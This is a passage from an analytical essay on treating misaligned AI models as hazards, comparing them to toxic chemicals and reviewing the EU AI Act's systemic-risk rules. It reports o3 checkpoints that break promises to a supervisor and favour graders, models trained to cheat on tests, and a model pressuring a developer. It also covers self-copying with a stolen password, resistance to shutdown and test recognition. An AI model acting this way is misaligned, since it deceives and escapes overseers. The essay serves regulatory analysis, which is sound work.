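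They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. Unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, these copies had no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whether it conflicted with the developers, the users or an invented EU law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed little between checkpoints, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints just absorb documents better.

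The most striking results come from a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% |
| Late | 9% | 87% |

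The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents.

This is closer to a dose-response study than to hazard identification, with the amount of reinforcement learning as the dose. It meets several of Summerfield and colleagues' demands, since it tests a stated hypothesis and compares matched conditions. But its sample is a single training run, and most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. The documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways. Some support comes from two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Both sided with the grader more than they had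 before that training. In one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 points.

The table also shows why asking which of two models is more misaligned can be misleading. An inspector who tested both checkpoints only where the models believed that the grader rewards honesty would find that the late one broke fewer promises, 9% against 24%, and might conclude that training had made it safer. Under the other belief, the late checkpoint broke more than twice as many promises as the early one. Training made the model respond more strongly to the situation, so neither the weights nor the situation alone accounts for the broken promises. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property a model has on a particular range of tasks, and limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

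## Whether a misaligned goal makes a model hazardous in itself

Poisoning, like o3's broken promises, depends partly on the situation. Cyanide kills only when somebody takes it in, and toxicologists still attribute the hazard to the cyanide. The argument for treating a misaligned model the same way has three steps:

1. A model's weights fix its dispositions, which are the ways it would respond to the inputs it might receive.
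2. Some dispositions would lead to harm in conditions that the model could realistically meet.
3. Such a disposition is a built-in capacity for harm, which makes the model a hazard even while its weights sit unused on a disk.

A language model's weights determine how probable each possible next word is after a given text. Running the same weights on the same text with the same settings gives almost exactly the same probabilities. The weights therefore determine how the model would respond to prompts that nobody has typed yet, including those with cues such as the Python format that brought out misalignment in fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. The cue comes from outside the model, but a model with different weights might not respond to it that way.

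The second step depends on evidence about particular models. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A tendency like this can go unnoticed in training and cause trouble only when the setting changes.

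The third step needs more defence, because it assumes that a disposition belongs to a thing and not to its surroundings.

### Exact duplicates

*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) explains why a fragile glass can't be defined as one that would break if someone struck it, and credits C. B. Martin with refuting definitions of this kind. In one of Lewis's examples, a sorcerer watches over a favourite glass and, if anyone strikes it, will instantly cast a spell that stops it breaking. The glass would therefore survive a blow, although it is physically identical to the other fragile glasses from the same production line.

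Lewis's test is to compare exact duplicates, because two things with the same internal make-up have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. The unprotected glasses are fragile, so the sorcerer's glass must be fragile too, and the protection comes from the sorcerer. Lewis's other example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. An exact duplicate of Willie without the brother would be harmless, so the dangerous disposition is the brother's.

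Anyone with a model's weights can make an exact copy of the model, which isn't possible with a glass. Suppose a company runs one copy behind a filter that blocks every dangerous command and another copy with no filter, and only the second does any damage. By Lewis's test, both copies are equally disposed to issue the commands, and the filter corresponds to the sorcerer in his example. The model is therefore equally hazardous in both cases, although the filtered system may well be safe.

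The test also helps with system prompts, which can shift a model's propensities even though they aren't part of its weights. A model that is cautious under one prompt and reckless under another has both dispositions whichever prompt it is given, just as a glass that is safe in warm water may crack in boiling water.

A disposition can count as harmful even if something else does the final damage. Lewis points out that HIV weakens people's defences rather than directly attacking the processes that keep them alive. Other infections then kill them, but people still call HIV a lethal virus. Similarly, a model that slips security holes into its users' programs is hazardous even if a human thief is the one who exploits them.

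Philosophers including Jennifer McKitrick (2003) have argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them without changing internally. For example, a key loses its power to open a particular door when a locksmith changes the lock. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies partly by appealing to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. Someone who shares that intuition could say that the key still has the power to open any lock of the right shape, whether or not one exists.

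The same choice arises with a model that can break into a certain bank. If the bank fixes its software, the model can no longer break in, although the model's weights haven't changed and it can still exploit the same kind of flaw wherever it remains. A regulator could describe the hazard as the ability to break into that bank or as the ability to exploit that kind of flaw, but the first description will go out of date sooner.

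This dispute matters less in practice if the regulator states the conditions. Chocolate poisons dogs at doses that are harmless to people, so a toxicologist has to specify the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first step in analysing a word like "poisonous" is to specify the effect and the conditions that trigger it. Lewis says that a definition of "poison" should mention swallowing it without the antidote. "Misaligned" also needs a stated effect and conditions, because an inspector can test whether a model tends to falsify results when its task is failing, but can't test the bare statement that it is misaligned.

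### Safety and context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying the context in which a model operates. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link to a malicious page that the model never sees. Guaranteeing that a model never writes a phishing email would therefore require it to refuse to write any emails, just as guaranteeing that it never helps a bioterrorist would require it to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

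The argument is persuasive about misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is their main subject. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. In the phishing case, the harmful purpose comes from the user, and the model lacks the information to detect it. A misaligned model has a harmful tendency of its own. A programmer who asks for working code and gets code with a hidden security hole has not misused the model, and the hole would be welcome in very few contexts.

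*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. That is sensible, but where to act is a separate question from where the hazard lies. Opening a window may be the best response to a toxic solvent, even though the toxicity is a property of the solvent.

Safety engineers have a broader objection, which is that a model, like a valve, cannot be a hazard on its own. This follows from the definition used by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents. She defines a hazard as a state of a whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather in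 which it will operate. They call this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" work on the most advanced models covers questions that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

Part of this disagreement is only about words. If chlorine leaks from a tank beside a crowded workshop, a toxicologist will call the chlorine the hazard, while an engineer may use the word only for the leaking tank and the crowd. Both descriptions are useful, and engineers also test parts separately. If a company's system causes harm with one model and stops causing harm when the company switches to another, it makes sense to blame the first model.

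In Leveson's approach, accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. For example, an agent that isn't misaligned may follow one team's order to free up storage and delete records that another team needs. Showing that a model isn't misaligned therefore doesn't show that the system containing it is safe. The argument for also examining the model itself is that nobody can list in advance all the conditions in which a general-purpose model will be used.

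### Models without stable goals

A model might have no goals, and so no misaligned ones. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent machine would need desires, since most technology performs tasks without wanting anything except in a metaphorical sense. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious whether artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimizing them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers language models not very agentic on their own, though developers can build them into larger systems that plan and act.

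Something can be hazardous without having a goal, as cyanide is. Thorstad explains that some writers define misalignment by an agent's goals and others by its behaviour. Behaviour is enough to identify a hazard. If a model falsifies results in 3% of failing tasks, an inspector can record this without deciding whether the model has a goal.

A model's goals affect how far the hazard finding extends. If the model falsifies results because it is pursuing high scores, it will probably cheat on other graded tasks, but if it has only picked up a habit from one set of training examples, it may not cheat elsewhere. Without evidence of a stable goal, an inspector should limit the hazard finding to conditions like those in the tests, as the researchers who studied o3 did.

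### Weak and strong models

A misaligned model may also be too weak to do much harm. If it tries to sabotage a company's software but writes such poor code that every reviewer rejects it, the company is unlikely to be harmed. This is a reason to include capability in the description of the hazard. Capability is somewhat like a chemical's potency, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same opportunity.

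| | Low propensity for harm | High propensity for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Little hazard, mostly from mistakes | A hazard of low potency, because most attempts fail |
| High capability | Little hazard from the model's own tendencies, but a serious one if someone makes it cause harm | A serious hazard even if every user means well |

Some harmful acts take almost no skill. A weak model with an administrator's password can delete a database with one command, so a low score on a programming test doesn't make it safe to give the model the password.

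A capable model with good propensities can still be a hazard in itself, because a malicious user can use it to cause harm. Its propensities may also be easier to change than its capabilities, as the fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code suggests. Misalignment matters most in capable models, because they can then cause harm without a malicious user.

### Where to draw the line

If any capacity for harm counts, everything is a hazard. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues make this point about chemicals. Almost any model is misaligned to some degree, and Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If any misalignment made a model a hazard, the label would cover almost every model and be no use to a regulator.

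Chemical regulators deal with this by setting cut-offs. Enough table salt will kill a person, but the EU doesn't class it as acutely toxic, because the dose that kills half of a group of rats is about 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the EU's mildest class for swallowed poisons stops at 2,000. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but any sensible cut-off would separate salt from cyanide. Similarly, people don't call a steel beam fragile just because enough force would snap it.

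A cut-off for models would have to account for how bad the harm is, how often the model would cause it, and how ordinary the triggering conditions are. The second step of the argument refers to realistic conditions because of this last factor. A model that misbehaves only after someone types a particular string of 200 random characters has a harmful disposition in the philosopher's sense, but the string is so unlikely to be typed by accident that a regulator could reasonably ignore the disposition. The regulator couldn't reasonably ignore it if an ordinary coding request were enough to trigger the misbehavior.

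Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to threaten humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to how bad it would be for people to lose control of their future. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that achieving the goal could outweigh that loss. Thorstad argues that evidence of milder misalignment doesn't establish either of them, which seems right. But a model that falsified the results of drug trials would be hazardous enough to justify a rule, even though it would be nowhere near a threat to humanity.

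### A hazard that can widen its own exposure

The comparison between models and chemicals is weakest for exposure. A chemical doesn't act to increase people's exposure to it. Toxicologists can study toxicity and exposure separately because making a chemical more toxic doesn't generally put more people in contact with it.

A capable agent might change how much people are exposed to it. *The shutdown problem* lists ways in which future agents could resist being switched off, such as making threats, copying themselves to new servers or blocking people's access to the power supply. An agent that copied itself to a new server would reach people and machines its operator never meant it to reach. Claude Mythos 5 has already put pressure on a real developer during a test.

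A few ordinary hazards increase exposure to themselves. Nicotine is addictive, so people who take it tend to take more. Viruses are a closer comparison to a misaligned model because they multiply and spread from one host to the next, but they can't work out what is containing them and plan a way around it. An agent that could do this would adapt to whatever limits its operator set, so an exposure estimate based on those limits would be too low.

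### Instrumental convergence

Some philosophers argue that a wide range of agents would have reason to increase their access, whatever they ultimately wanted. Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008. Bostrom (2012) then combined two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. The intermediate goals usually listed include survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

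For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate faster with more computers, and it can't calculate at all if someone switches it off. If the thesis is true, people could predict, without knowing such an agent's goal, that it would try to widen its access.

Gallow's criticism starts by distinguishing what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would be useful to Thorstad too, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it.

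To make the thesis precise, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires someone has drawn at random. Each way the world might turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy those desires. Sia judges an option A by its expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable A would make each outcome:

expected utility of A = sum over all W of D(W) × probability of W given A

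Sia chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour option A over option B as the reverse. If Sia had to choose once between seizing a data centre and leaving it alone, and we knew nothing about Sia's desires, we would have no reason to expect Sia to seize it.

With three or more options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

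- Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option that leads to a mixture of outcomes tends to get a middling score, because good and bad outcomes average out. If the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution, the scores of an option that leads evenly to four outcomes vary only half as much as those of an option with one certain outcome. The certain option is therefore more likely to come first, and also more likely to come last.
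- In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, because a future Sia with different desires might choose something the present Sia doesn't want.
- Sia is more likely to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia ten different prizes, one a day, and Sia can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be the favourite, Sia will take the first prize one time in ten and wait the other nine.

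Gallow shows that the third bias can have the opposite effect of a desire for power, even though it sounds like one. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each round of roulette carries a one-in-six chance of death, and surviving it brings the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because playing could lead to more choices. Gallow also warns that the more likely of two choices may still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither.

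Gallow's results for one-off decisions do little to weaken the thesis, because it is about agents trying to improve their position for later. The results for a series of decisions are more relevant, and Gallow finds a weak form of convergence there. The assumption that desires are random is also artificial. Gallow accepts that training an agent for a task may make it want to do that task. That desire could make the agent safer, but many ordinary tasks go faster with more computers and passwords.

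Tarsney uses a similar method and finds at least some truth in the thesis that agents with most goals would seek power. But an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't tell which of its options would give it more power. An agent might have to choose between money and influential friends, and the better choice would depend on its goals. Tarsney finds the thesis more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

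Other philosophers question separate parts of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent needn't preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and considers whether existing accounts can support the conclusions about danger. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if many agents would try to stay switched on, the conclusion that they would cause a catastrophe requires substantial further assumptions.

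Thorstad is also sceptical that language models would pursue a goal regardless of the harm. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely as the machines in older thought experiments, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task with real tools.

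These criticisms make it hard to argue from theory alone that most possible agents would seek power. But even without that general claim, a regulator has reason to worry about exposure if a particular model, on realistic tasks, sometimes gains access that nobody meant to give it. Researchers can test each model for this.

### Repeated opportunities

A small probability of harm can add up when a model has many opportunities to cause it. Let p be the probability that the model causes serious harm at any one opportunity, and n the number of opportunities. If the opportunities are independent, the probability that nothing goes wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

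probability of at least one harmful act = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and n is one million, the probability of at least one harmful act is about 63%. With 100,000 opportunities it is about 10%, and with 10 million it is over 99.99%. The expected number of harmful acts in a million opportunities is one, but the actual number could be zero or more than one. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of seeing no harm, and that result would reveal very little about whether p was one in a million or zero. Models can also recognize some tests, so the true p may be higher than the tests suggest.

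The independence assumption is questionable because every copy of a model has the same weights. If an unusual prompt makes one copy misbehave, it will probably make the others misbehave too, so harmful acts will cluster when many copies receive that prompt on the same day. For the same average number of harmful acts, clustering makes a period with no harm more likely, but it also means more harmful acts on the days when they occur.

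The calculation changes more fundamentally if n depends on what the model does. Suppose a company runs one copy of a model, which has 1,000 opportunities a week. Over ten weeks n is 10,000, and the probability of harm is about 1%. Suppose instead that the model copies itself to other servers, doubling the number of copies every week. The copies would have 1,000 opportunities in the first week, 2,000 in the second and 512,000 in the tenth, or 1,023,000 in all. The probability of harm would be about 64%, although p hasn't changed.

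An assessor who thought there was a 10% chance of the model spreading like this would have to average the two cases:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 64% = 7.3%

Nearly nine tenths of this risk comes from the case where the model spreads. An assessor who measured the planned use perfectly, but assumed the model would stay within it, would report a risk of 1%, which is too low by a factor of seven. The doubling is hypothetical and deliberately dramatic, but the same error arises whenever an agent obtains a password or account that its operator didn't intend it to have.

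A model that might widen its own access is a problem for rules that depend on a separate estimate of exposure. If a model can't or won't widen its access, a regulator can estimate exposure from the planned use, as with a solvent. For a more capable model, the regulator has to study the hazard first to know whether the exposure estimate is reliable. This is a reason for a hazard to trigger at least an assessment. It doesn't by itself justify a ban, since the assessment may find that the model stays within its limits.

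### Keeping a model inside the company

Never releasing its most capable models is one apparent way for a developer to limit exposure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

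Restricting a model to internal use would reduce one kind of exposure, because members of the public would no longer give it instructions. It would also prevent the loss of control that comes with publishing the weights. But a company's staff may give the model much more access than a public chat window does, for example so that it can write the company's software or help train the next model. They can also give it many tasks. If 1,000 employees each give it 100 tasks a day, and each task is an opportunity for harm, it will have a million opportunities in ten days.

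People outside the company may be exposed too, even if they never use the model. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mills's sources also said that the newest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many of these sources are anonymous, and some have an interest in the outcome of the debate, so their general impressions deserve some caution. The hack is stronger evidence because it happened to another company.

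A model's work can also reach the public when the model itself is not released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof, but a hidden flaw in software a company wrote with an internal model could reach millions of customers before anyone noticed it. Mills adds that some people favor keeping the most capable models inside the companies while selling products based on them to businesses and scientists, which would bring back some of the public exposure.

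An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Chemical law offers some support for this view. A solvent that is never sold can still poison the people who make it, and US law on toxic substances counts manufacture among a chemical's conditions of use. An AI law that applied only from release would not cover the corresponding stage, when the developer's staff are already using the model and outsiders may know nothing about it.

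## The EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for particular uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. The model rules put their heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models, and some of these duties begin before release. A developer whose model falls into this class must assess the model's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, but doesn't have to withdraw it because of the classification alone. REACH similarly makes a chemical company assess exposure once its product turns out to be hazardous. The comparison needs testing, though, because the Act describes the whole scheme in terms of risk.

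### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act, in the text that the European Commission keeps online, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A toxicologist would say much the same. Three other definitions decide which models the rules cover:

- A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market.
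- High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

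The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with its competitors, and a model can fall behind the leaders without any change to its weights. Toxicology has no equivalent, since cyanide doesn't become less toxic when a chemist makes a stronger poison. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the set of covered models may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. Two exact copies of a model, one released in 2025 and the other in 2030, could therefore belong to different legal classes. They would have the same dispositions by Lewis's test, so the legal class doesn't depend only on the model's built-in properties.

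### Compute, notification and rebuttal

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can judge with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

For the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission can change the higher threshold through secondary legislation, and its online guidance describes that threshold as under review.

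Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes compute as an approximation of a model's capabilities. The compute total covers the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. How well compute tracks danger is disputed, but it has the practical advantage of being known early. Developers allocate compute well in advance, according to Recital 112, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

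The presumption applies before anyone has found that the model can do anything dangerous, as does the stricter group rule for bisphenols. A mistaken presumption does less harm for AI models, because it leads to an assessment rather than a ban.

Article 52 requires the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class.

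According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines require a provider's rebuttal to rest on the model's capabilities. A company could argue that an expensive training run went badly and that the model scores far below its competitors. A promise to sell the model to only a few hundred customers would probably fail as a rebuttal, because it concerns exposure.

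### Designation: the model and its reach

The second route lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII has seven criteria for this decision:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The model |
| Quality or size of the training data | The model |
| Training compute | The model |
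| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | The model |
| Benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Mostly the model, but partly its surroundings |
| Impact on the EU market because of reach | Reach |
| Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The last two criteria concern something like exposure. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so reaching the threshold doesn't automatically put a model in the class. The fifth criterion is a mixture because it includes tool access, which is an affordance. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation.

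It isn't clear whether reach alone could be enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Suppose a weak chatbot has 50 million European users. Recital 111 treats high capabilities *or* significant reach as grounds for classification, and Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact". But Article 3 limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, which a weak chatbot lacks. The Commission would have an easier case if it could tie the chatbot's effects to something that only the leading models do well.

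None of the seven criteria measures misalignment. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, they greatly changed its propensities but barely changed its parameter count, total compute or number of users, so the original and the misaligned copy would be classified the same way. A small model with terrible propensities and few users would probably not be classified as having systemic risk. Six months after the Commission designates a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons, and the Commission judges them by the same criteria.

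### The duties that follow

Article 55 sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

1. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. They must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
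4. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of these duties is a ban. According to Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market, and the duties apply whether the provider sells the model alone or inside a product.

Article 55 is short, and a code of practice supplies most of the detail. Providers may show that they comply by following the code or by other adequate means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties into ten commitments. A signatory must identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process.

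Every signatory has to consider four risks, whatever its model is for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

### Where misalignment enters

The Code lists misalignment as one possible source of loss of control, along with self-replication, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The Act is vaguer. Recital 110 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" that international discussions have identified.

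The Code also has a longer list of possible sources for all systemic risks, with 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. The capabilities include copying oneself, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems. The third group includes how the provider releases the model, how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards, its access to tools and its number of users.

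Signatories therefore have to consider misalignment, but the Code doesn't prescribe a fixed response if they find it. The duty to test for it is also somewhat loose. Evaluations must assess the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so a provider could arguably examine some risks through capability tests alone. That would be hard to defend for loss of control, since the Code names misalignment as a cause of it.

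The instructions for testing are stricter. Evaluators must draw out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and must minimize the chance that the model deceives them by deliberately doing badly. This responds to the concern that Claude Mythos 5's successors may have behaved well only because they recognized the test. Evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider then reports how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. EPA would have avoided much of its dispute over methylene chloride if it had always published two estimates, one for workers with respirators and one for workers without.

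Signatories can skip the independent evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already passed. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on benchmarks relevant to the risk, and the provider must know of no difference in propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. This saves work when a company releases a smaller version of a model it understands well. But capability benchmarks are weak evidence about misalignment, and "no known difference" may only mean that nobody has looked. Manufacturers similarly mistook a lack of evidence of harm for safety when they replaced BPA with the less studied BPS.

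### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities or estimates of risk. A provider could define a tier for loss of control by whether a model can copy itself to another server, without considering how often it tries to.

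That makes some sense as a precaution, because capability is easier to measure than misalignment, which can stay hidden until a particular cue appears. A model that can't copy itself won't, however badly it is aligned. But among models that have the capability, the tier alone doesn't separate those that would use it recklessly from those that almost never would.

The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but it can do so without numbers, for example by rating the risk "moderate" or by using a grid that rates probability as "unlikely" and impact as "high". The provider then applies a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail, and improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment. This margin is the counterpart of the toxicologist's uncertainty factors, but the Code has no default like EPA's factor of ten, so two companies with identical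 test results could choose very different margins.

A provider may proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable by its own criteria. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must first make them acceptable, and until then hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Code applies this rule to development and use as well as sale, so on its face a signatory should also pause training or internal use when the risk is too high.

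In chemical regulation, a public agency usually sets the reference dose. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company that will profit from the release sets the acceptable level of risk and decides whether its own model meets it. The National Research Council's committee wanted risk assessment kept separate from decisions about what to do, and the Code calls for some separation inside the company. A provider can satisfy this part of the Code by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing these roles, because the Commission thought this measure needed the most clarification. The AI Office also receives the provider's full reasoning. These checks help, but no regulator chooses the standard in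 advance.

### An invented model

Suppose a company in Lyon plans a model called Heron. It will have 100 billion parameters, and the company will train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers commonly estimate about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 10^11 parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That 9 × 10^24 FLOP is just below the threshold of 10^25. But the company also plans to use 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. This brings the total to 1.15 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

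The company approves this plan on 1 February 2027. Since it now knows that Heron will cross the threshold, it has until 15 February to notify the Commission, even though training hasn't started. If it signed the Code and notifies on the last day, it must finish its safety framework, the document that explains how it will handle systemic risk, by 15 March. It considers contesting the classification because it intends to sell Heron to only 300 law firms, but its lawyers advise that having so few customers won't help.

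In one of the company's loss-of-control scenarios, Heron finds an administrator's password in a law firm's files and uses it to copy itself to an outside server. A model reaches the company's tier for this ability if it can copy itself in 20% of tests when told to try, and the company acts at 10% to leave a margin. Heron succeeds in 60 tests out of 200, or 30%. This is a hazard finding, and it would be the same if Heron had no customers.

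The company then tests propensity. It gives Heron 1,000 ordinary legal tasks with a password left among the files, and Heron uses the password without permission in eight of them. After further training, it does so in none of 1,000 tasks. This is encouraging, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

To judge the risk, the company needs exposure figures. It expects the law firms to run 15,000 tasks a day and one task in 100 to contain a stray password, so Heron would have 150 opportunities a day to misuse one. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, Heron would misuse a password about once every two days.

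The company decides this is too much. It blocks connections from Heron's workspace to outside servers and adds a program that removes passwords from files before Heron opens them. It has testers try to defeat both safeguards, and outside evaluators examine the model. In the next assessment, it rates the scenario as unlikely but high-impact, a combination its criteria allow.

By the day of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. One such condition is giving Heron open access to the internet. If the company later wants to sell a version with that access, it must first repeat the full assessment, even if it doesn't change the weights.

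The extra training probably made Heron less hazardous, but the company released it because of the other safeguards, which limit what Heron can reach. A chemical company would call these safeguards exposure controls. The result also depends on the company's choice of 20% for the tier and on what it means by "unlikely". A more cautious company could have found the same model unacceptable without breaking any rule in the Code.

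### Is this hazard-triggered assessment?

The Act's supporters and critics usually call it risk-based. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as product-safety legislation with stricter requirements for systems that pose higher risks. The wording supports the risk-based label, since the Act defines risk by probability and severity. Under the Code, signatories are to read its list of systemic risks in light of that definition when in doubt. According to Recital 110, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

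A statute's use of the word "risk" doesn't show that risk triggers the classification. A better test is whether the classification changes when exposure changes and the model stays the same. On the compute route, exposure makes no difference to whether the duties apply. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is presumed to be in the class even if it has ten users, and one trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside it even if it has ten million, unless the Commission designates it.

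Exposure can matter when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, because the Commission has to consider the number of users. Designation therefore mixes hazard and exposure, and it would look more like a risk-based trigger if the Commission designated a model mainly for its popularity.

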